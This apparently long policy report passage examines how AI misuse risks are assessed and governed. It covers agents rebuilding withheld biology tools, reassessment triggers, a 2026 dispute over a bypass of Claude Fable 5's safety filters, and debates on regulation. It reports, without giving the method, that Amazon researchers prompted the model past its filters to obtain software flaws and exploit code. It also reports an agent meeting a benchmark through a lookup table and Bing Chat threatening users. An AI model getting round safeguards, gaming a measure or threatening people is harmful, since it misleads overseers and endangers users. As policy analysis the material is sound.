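A restricted capability can also spread when someone rebuilds it. Developers of specialised AI tools for biology sometimes publish a paper but withhold the code, to make money or to limit misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether general-purpose coding agents could recreate such tools.

The researchers chose three tools used in legitimate research. ProteinMPNN designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures, and the third, which they don't name because it is commercially sensitive, designs molecules. Four AI models tried to rebuild each tool six times, three times with only the paper's abstract and three times with the full text. The researchers gave the models training data but no internet access, and allowed 12 hours on one graphics chip for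 each attempt. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure.

| | ProteinMPNN | Unnamed molecular tool | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average for any agent, given the full paper | 109.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 100.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 22.8% (Claude Opus 5), excluding lookup tables |
| Average cost of an attempt | $19 | $13 | $31 |

The scores above 100% don't mean that the agents made better tools, because the agents were optimising for a single measure. For the unnamed tool, that measure was only whether the proposed molecules were chemically valid, and every agent did well on it. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match RFdiffusion3, but it had built a table of known protein structures that its program looked up. No agent clearly recreated RFdiffusion3. The original training code also failed to do so within 12 hours, so the time limit may have been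 the obstacle.

Some agents may have remembered the published code from training. An AI judge found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the three. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a new tool that is not in any model's training data.

Even so, withholding the code of a simple tool looks like weak protection if its description and data are public. With the full paper, the agent that used Kimi K3 averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN. Claude Fable 5 refused to attempt the task, but an attacker could download Kimi K3 instead. The agents did not have to find or collect the training data, and for a dangerous tool that could be the harder part. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest studying controls on data. In a threat model, the assessor should record both whether the code is public and whether an attacker could get the data.

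### When to assess again

With lags this short, an assessment needs to state when it should be repeated. The table compares the conditions for this in Meta's framework with those in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI.

| Trigger | Meta | Concordia AI and Z.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | A new model trained from scratch, or an update that uses substantially more computing or crosses a risk threshold | A material change in training data, later training methods or architecture |
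| New tools | Tools, agent software or types of input that materially increase relevant capabilities | A material change in tool use or agent abilities |
| Wider access | A move from closed to open release | A change in how the developer releases the model |
| Incident | A major incident involving the model | Shared incident reports inform continuing risk management |
| Set interval | A review of the framework at least once a year | A periodic review of cumulative trends |

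Much depends on which changes count as "material", because Meta presumes that a model keeps its old risk level after non-material changes, even if they increase a relevant capability. This saves the company from repeating every test after a minor adjustment, but ten minor adjustments could add up in the same way as ten small releases. The trigger for computing is better designed. Meta measures the increase in computing from the last version with a published risk report, so small increases add up until they trigger a new report. However, Meta doesn't say how large an increase counts as substantial.

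A yearly review suits the framework's definitions and procedures but is too slow for the risk estimates. Within a year, open-weight models could overtake the closed models that were available at the start. The frameworks also focus mostly on changes to the developer's own model. Meta has a general rule to update a report when circumstances materially alter the earlier assessment, which could cover a rival's release or a collapse in defences. Naming such events in advance would be safer. In the hospital example, an assessor could list any open-weight model that passes a given exploit test as a trigger for an update.

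### Warning levels

A capability threshold is of little use if a model passes it before testing is finished, so developers can set an earlier level that prompts closer study. Tse and colleagues call these earlier levels "yellow lines", as distinct from the "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes. They recommend a restricted or gradual release for models whose risk is tolerable only with safeguards. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners, and published the weights only after safety evaluations.

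Meta uses indicators during development for a similar purpose. For example, it would typically run cyber tests on a model that reaches a certain standard of coding ability, and red-teamers test a model that does well enough on relevant skills. Meta's framework doesn't state the scores that trigger these steps, so an outsider can't check whether Meta started a test when it should have.

The right distance between the warning and the threshold depends on how fast models improve and how long a full assessment takes. If ability doubles at a steady rate:

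warning level = threshold ÷ 2^(length of assessment ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at cyber tasks that take an expert 20 hours. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, the warning level should be about 13 hours if an assessment takes three months, and about six hours if it takes eight. Newer models have exceeded that trend, so a careful developer would set both levels lower. Incomplete elicitation is another reason for a margin, because a model that scores 13 hours in a hurried test might manage 20 with better tools.

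### Which findings carry over

An assessor who started over after every release would never catch up. Much of a threat model can be reused because it describes conditions outside the AI system, and it stays useful until those conditions change. A new AI release doesn't determine whether small hospitals keep offline backups, how gangs collect ransoms or what equipment a laboratory needs.

Evidence that a model can do something also remains valid, particularly if its weights are public. A later model might lack the ability, but anyone with a copy of the old model can still use it.

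One model's failures are weak evidence about what another model can do, so the zero scores in Reflection's trial reveal little about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ruling out a capability in one model doesn't rule it out in its successor. It may not even rule it out in the same model with a new agent program, as RAND found when an agent quickly solved hacking challenges that had defeated nearly all of RAND's human participants. Refusals and other safeguards also need retesting, because further training can weaken them, even unintentionally.

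Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because new releases can't change its finding that Beam added little to what was public in November 2026. But the finding applies only to the version Reflection tested, not to one that somebody has retrained or connected to a specialised biology tool.

Results from trials with people can carry over in part, because the difficulty of handling cells changes slowly, while the quality of a model's advice can change within months. Between the proposed twice-yearly trials, an assessor can keep the old estimate for the manual steps and update only the estimate for the planning steps.

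When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the owner of the hospital table would have needed to revise the rows on building an exploit and spreading through the network, but not the row on collecting the ransom.

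## How governments and laboratories share the work

No single organisation has all the information that the owner of the hospital table would need to revise those rows. A laboratory knows how well its model builds exploits and what its customers ask it to do. Police know how gangs collect ransoms, and health officials can find out which hospitals run old software. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign states are trying to use advanced models in attacks, but they keep most of that secret.

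Knowledge is more sharply divided between governments and laboratories for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks. Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that cyberattacks are common and that companies and agencies already have ways to exchange unclassified information about them. For biological threats, there are few known cases to learn from, much of the relevant intelligence is highly sensitive, and no comparable channel exists. An AI laboratory therefore can't easily check whether its model helps with the step at which a real weapons programme failed. Government scientists may know which step that was, but they may never have used the model without its safeguards.

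The law can also discourage sharing. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and rules against the spread of weapons both limit who may receive a dangerous test result. A laboratory that shares a result with the wrong person risks civil or criminal penalties, so it may be safer to say nothing. Competing laboratories that pool their findings also risk violating antitrust law.

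### Executive Order 14409

The US government's main attempt to combine the two kinds of knowledge is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

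Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also choose those partners together with officials. The order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The 30 days come before release to partners, which may be long before the public gets the model. They are also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. A full 30-day government review would probably have delayed some partners' access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff wide use of an early version on 24 February, and a review starting that day would have ended on 26 March. By 7 April, many partners had been using the model for several weeks.

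Other parts of the order concern potential victims. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could speed up repairs in the hospital example. But a researcher quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* warns that many hospitals have small budgets and security teams, and that a powerful model won't make them safer unless somebody builds it into tools they can use.

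A White House official said the government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell how capable a model must be for the framework to cover it.

Critics had already found several gaps in the framework. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could escape designation. O'Brien, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, wants the NSA to also consider models that companies build only for their own use, because they often run their strongest models internally long before any release. A colleague, Theo Bearman, warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers give them.

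The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a major developer could decline to take part. The Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in the next financial year. A government store of model details and threat data would also be an attractive target for spies.

### The two testing institutes

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States do much of the governments' share of this work. AISI tests models and safeguards, and publishes many of its test results, including some relevant to a company's own rating of its model. CAISI, which is part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

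CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service they did not provide for public reporting of the results. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) say that CAISI has more AI expertise than any other part of the government and that most other agencies lack such expertise. They want voluntary reviews to go through CAISI. The executive order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the decision to the NSA and a consulting role to NIST's director. The NSA has expertise in attacking and defending networks, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control and have little experience of regulating domestic companies.

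### The Mythos episode

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped a release by other means. The dates below come from Anthropic's announcements and the order, except for Amazon's warning, which Cai and Haslett (2026) reported for Politico in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners in Project Glasswing |
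| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the White House that users can get round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
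| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Some later accounts differ slightly. Hersman, for example, says that access returned on 30 June and that Anthropic held back Mythos 5 in the spring, although the model it held back was Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5 to trusted defenders with the cyber safeguards lifted. The safety of the public release therefore depended on the filters. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

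According to Cai and Haslett's anonymous sources in the administration, senior officials spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before imposing export controls. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and the controls were meant to make it do so. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

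Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, in a letter that did not specify the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. In its view, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models would do without a jailbreak. The company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

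After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published more detailed tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no marginal risk. The government does not seem to have published its own technical account, and outsiders know CAISI's view mainly through Anthropic. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

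Anthropic and the officials could both be right about the facts and still disagree. Anthropic compared what this bypass revealed with what attackers could already get elsewhere. The officials seem to have been more concerned that somebody had got past the safeguards within two days of a release that the company had called safe. A harmless bypass is some evidence, though weak, that a harmful one exists. That evidence was stronger because AISI had made progress before the launch towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, although nobody had found a complete one.

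The claim that Anthropic refused a fix is harder to judge. The company did not directly address it in its June statements. By 30 June it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, so a fix was possible, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic may have thought this drawback too great to justify fixing a bypass it considered minor.

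More testing before release might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and private testers had already taken part in thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards. The two sides had no agreed standard for which failures would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find out about.

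Amazon's technique shows why such a scale needs careful design. Based on Anthropic's evidence, it would score low for added capability, but it might score high for ease because it took so little skill. Adding the two scores could make the technique look moderately serious, while multiplying them would keep the total low because the capability score is low. Multiplying seems better for measuring marginal risk, since an easy way to get a capability everyone already has does little harm.

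The episode also gave laboratories less reason to rely on the executive order's voluntary language. The order's ban on new licensing requirements applies only to powers claimed under the same section, and the government used export controls instead. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of such controls on AI. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, officials also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model that month, then lifted both sets of restrictions. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after a review.

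### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) revealed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Before telling the public, the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

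The starting point was better than in June, because the public didn't have the models and there was no product to withdraw. The laboratories and the government also agreed that organisations should move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

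The public message was still confused. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A separate notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports. The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had to work that out. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), markets were shaken, and the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm fears.

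Outsiders can't complete a threat profile from what the companies have published, which shows roughly what the models can do but not which systems are exposed, how expensive an attack would be or who could repeat the work. Britain's cybersecurity agency provided one outside check by confirming, after a US briefing, that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

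Withholding the details does less harm here than in many other cases, because a hospital can start replacing its old encryption without knowing which algorithm is weak. But without the details, the hospital will find it harder to set priorities. If it can afford to replace only one system this year, it would want to know whether its patient records or remote logins are more exposed.

After June, Leicht and Phillips-Robins worried that executives might keep quiet about a dangerous capability if telling the government could lead to a ban. In the December case, Anthropic and OpenAI came forward anyway, but they rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, so they had a strong reason to want it replaced quickly. A company that found its model could help design a pathogen would have less to gain from reporting it and perhaps more to lose. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many such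 findings have gone unreported.

### What the law requires

Reporting laws make governments less dependent on laboratories' goodwill. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU market. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

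California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which partly fills a gap in the federal order.

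Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management, but it makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can check. The law responds to the evidence dilemma by generating information that later rules can use. This approach works only if somebody in government can tell a good assessment from a bad one, and Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen the organisations that do this.

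New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

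None of these laws requires a developer to get government approval before release. The incident rules cover events, but many of the most important warnings come from discoveries about what a model can do. Finding the cryptographic weaknesses would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, because no one had been hurt and no model had escaped control. A company could meet every reporting deadline and still tell no one that its unreleased model had acquired a dangerous skill, at least until its next risk summary was due.

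### Proposals for closer work

The proposals that followed the Mythos episode would each move a different kind of information.

| | Threat fusion centre | Embedded assessments | Mandatory government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Hersman | GovAI | Microsoft |
| Who does the work | Government and company staff with security clearances | Independent evaluators inside the company | Government testers |
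| What they would learn | How real adversaries seek and use dangerous capabilities | How a company uses, monitors and restrains its own models | What the most advanced models can do before release |
| Basis | Partnership, with legal protection for companies that share | Agreement with the developer | Law |

Hersman's centre would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies would send it suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about their models' capabilities, but not identifiable user logs. Intelligence agencies would tell it what real adversaries are attempting, and the centre would run classified tests of models. Hersman wants firewalls to stop agencies from using the shared data to punish companies or prosecute their users, and safe harbours to limit the liability of companies that share in good faith.

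This would improve the rows of a threat profile that laboratories know least about. A company could find out that real groups are struggling to obtain materials, and then worry less about how well a model explains a procedure. But the firewall would be difficult to maintain. If a company's data revealed that its newly released model was helping a group plan an attack, officials could hardly be expected to ignore it when deciding whether to restrict the model. The centre would need rules for such emergencies, and companies would want to know them before sharing anything.

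GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. At first, they would continuously assess how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have linked the odd behaviour that one team noticed in May to the July break-in at Hugging Face sooner than the company did. But because these areas concern a company's own use of its models, the evaluators would learn little about whether gangs can use the models to attack hospitals.

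In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside tests by companies and qualified outsiders. It also wants laws that give governments graduated powers in advance, from demanding more information and testing to limiting access to computing power where necessary. These measures would cover developers that decline to take part in voluntary schemes. Anthropic also supports letting governments block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

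Microsoft has a commercial interest in such rules because it sells access to other companies' models as well as developing its own, and the heaviest duties would fall on whoever is at the frontier. Its proposal would also still need standards for interpreting test results. Even with a legal duty to test, officials in June would not have known how bad a jailbreak had to be.

The three proposals could work together, since a government tester would test better with intelligence from Hersman's fusion centre and an embedded evaluator's knowledge of how the company elicited its own results. If there were only enough money or staff for one at first, the choice would depend on the danger. For biological weapons, the missing information is mostly classified, which favours the fusion centre. For models that misbehave inside a laboratory, an embedded evaluator would see far more than an intelligence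 agency could.

### Secrecy, independence and staff

Keeping a benchmark secret stops developers from training a model on its questions. It also protects any weapons data or details of weak points in infrastructure that the tests contain and that nobody should publish. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Under the executive order, the NSA's director helps develop the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error.

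The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience of working with the agencies involved. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on government sponsors, often the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order doesn't define who qualifies for it.

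Laboratories have the clearest conflict of interest, because they earn money from the models they assess. Governments have conflicts too. The Department of Commerce, which imposed and lifted the June controls, also contains CAISI, whose researchers tested the disputed safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that good relations with the White House may have mattered at least as much as safety standards. After June, Anthropic promised government testers technical staff and a significant amount of computing power. Testers need both, but an institute that relies on a company's computers may find it harder to criticise that company.

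Few people have the expertise to do this work, so they tend to move between the organisations involved. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives companies' incident reports. These moves spread useful knowledge and don't show that anyone acted improperly, but they do mean that an assessor may be judging a former colleague or a future employer. Publishing such links, as Singer and colleagues do, at least lets readers take them into account.

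Security clearance requirements shrink the pool of experts further. Hersman expects the clearance process to remain slow and the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. Agencies could give some experts a one-time briefing on a particular threat and write less classified versions of their reports for everyone else. The government could also borrow company staff for fixed periods. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the think tank's response to the order, recommends a reserve of experts who already have clearance, because officials can't hire and vet people in the middle of a crisis.

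Restricting access by nationality is difficult because laboratories recruit worldwide. The June directive, as Anthropic describes it, applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Some of the people who knew the safeguards best may have lost access just as the government was demanding a repair. As worded, the directive would also have barred AISI's British testers, who had made more progress towards breaking those safeguards than any other outside group that Anthropic mentioned at the launch.

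## Whether controls should wait for the assessment

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 first, and Anthropic published its detailed tests of the disputed bypass more than two weeks later. If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk. The argument for doing things in the opposite order runs as follows:

1. Controls chosen without a threat model tend to protect the wrong things.
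2. Controls that turn out to be unneeded cost real benefits.
3. Assessors can produce a useful assessment in time to act on it.
4. So assessment should come first.

Versions of this argument are common in debates about AI policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect several in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to criticise them. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risks. Bommasani and 16 other researchers make a narrower claim, that policymakers need strong evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies, which is easier to defend because it leaves room for cheap, reversible measures.

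### Controls that miss their target

In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Kevin Frazier argues that lawmakers have concentrated on familiar problems such as misleading media and bias, and have left new dangers in biology and cyberattacks largely unaddressed. Frazier also argues that broad rules burden small firms that make harmless tools.

Frazier's own proposals show how hard it is to target controls well. They include supervised access to biological design tools, partly because AI might let people without much scientific training develop biological weapons. The largest laboratory trial later found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no detectable gain. The proposals could still be right, because trained biologists or users of newer models may gain more, but a control designed for biologists would differ from one designed for novices.

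Rules can also miss their target because the technology changes. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a final run is only part of the cost, but a fixed sum in a statute would clearly have become outdated.

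The premise fails for controls that work against many kinds of attack. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whether a gang got in through an unknown flaw or with a stolen password, so recommending backups doesn't require a threat model of the newest AI system.

### What an unneeded control costs

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* to argue that restricting a technology because criminals might misuse it can do great harm. They also describe a 1995 bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online.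 The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, so it did not criminalize ordinary chemistry teaching.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that barriers to releasing models do nothing about dangerous uses inside the companies that build them. These barriers also lengthen the time a company has a model that independent experts can't examine.

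But the burden depends on the control. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, and later officials abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. This probably understates the work, because somebody has to compile the information, but the work is still trivial compared with losing a product. The premise is therefore a much better reason to hesitate over bans than over reporting rules.

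### Whether an assessment can finish in time

How long an assessment takes depends on the question. A laboratory can find out within a week whether its model builds working exploits. A trial of what novices can do with the model takes most of a year, and compiling a record of rare disasters takes decades. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a model's effects in society takes several weeks to several years.

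A developer may also have less time for the assessment than it planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days.

Assessors must also be in place before the model exists. Winter and Bullock point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft legal powers. The premise that a threat can be assessed before the capability spreads therefore holds for narrow technical questions if trained people have their tests ready, but it fails for most questions about what attackers will do.

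### The price of waiting

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because harm can occur while the assessors work. A temporary control is worth its cost during an assessment if:

chance that the model is dangerous × monthly harm the control would prevent > monthly cost of the control

In the invented hospital figures, a dangerous model added $130 million of damage a year, or nearly $11 million a month. Suppose that limiting access would prevent all of it and cost legitimate users $2 million a month. The limit is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 18%. At 30%, it prevents an expected $3.3 million of damage a month, but at 10% it prevents only $1.1 million, which is less than it costs.

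When a release can't be reversed, a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify waiting. Suppose an open-weight developer waits three months for an assessment, and the delay costs users $6 million. If the assessment would reliably detect the danger, and withholding the weights would then prevent a full year of damage, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject calculations of this kind, arguing that AI risk probabilities have no sound basis because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model of the process. Forecasters' estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, and if they run from 2% to 60%, the formula can't settle the hospital case. However, an official who declines to act is also relying on a judgement that the chance is low. The calculation at least shows which number people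 disagree about, and sometimes every plausible estimate leads to the same decision.

### When the demand for evidence becomes a delay

Casper and colleagues think that requiring evidence before imposing controls can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, since a firm can lose a court case because of a document. So a government that waits for proof is waiting for information that nobody has to produce and that some people have reason not to record.

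Industries have used demands for proof to their advantage. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in studies of many thousands of people, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. An argument made in bad faith about tobacco could also still be right about AI. Casper and colleagues object that the Bommasani article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't refute the article.

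The more useful part of the critique distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules reduce the ignorance.

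They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, a testing institute. American states have since added several.

Companies may object that such rules are burdensome and will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that lawmakers will read the information calmly. The broader argument shows that a lack of evidence is not a good reason to block the collection of evidence, but it leaves mostly intact the case for assessing a threat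 before imposing expensive restrictions.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor instead object that predicting misuse is the wrong basis for defence. In their example of a phishing attack, an attacker collects public information about a company's employees, picks a target and asks a model for a persuasive email. Each task is innocent by itself, and a model that receives only the last request can't tell phishing from marketing. They conclude that the main defences belong later in the attack, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening orders for genetic material and controlling dangerous supplies.

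These defences work whether or not attackers use AI, and whichever model they use. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands can fail all at once if someone steals the weights or another developer publishes an equivalent model. Kapoor and Narayanan add that free programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders made good use of these programs without any ban on them.

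One reply is that developers can see more than a single request, because they monitor accounts over time. Another is that automated flaw-finding may have been an easier test for defenders than current models, which can turn a published repair into a working exploit before users install it. A third is that the organisations that can least afford resilience have to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that hospitals and schools are poorly defended and that governments have neglected them. They also accept that short restrictions might help by giving defenders time to prepare.

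Building resilience also requires some prediction. A hospital that can afford only night-time monitoring or better backups has to decide which attack is more likely. And some harms can't be reversed, such as the death of a patient while the hospital's records are locked. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a complement to limits on capabilities, which is easier to defend than treating it as a replacement for them.

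### Building capacity before the danger is known

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare for it. Their argument rests on four assumptions: AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do; its military importance will require some government oversight; and the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. If a government starts only when the danger is plain, it will regulate late and badly. It should hire experts, collect information, protect whistleblowers and write flexible rules in advance.

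They would spend almost without limit on this. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the money for a measure many times over. That reasoning leaves out the size of the benefit. It also counts only the government's money, but people who understand both AI and virology are scarce, and a useless programme would take them from a useful one.

Winter and Bullock don't defend their ten-year assumption in the essay, but the argument still works without it, because governments already have plenty to assess in existing models. The dispute over Fable 5 shows a bigger weakness. Officials had testers but no agreed standard, so capacity has to include advance decisions about which findings would justify which action.

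### GPT-2

GPT-2 is an early example of a model that its developer restricted first and studied during the delay. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it maliciously to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), the company admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

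Outsiders also disagreed about it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers considered it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence of them.

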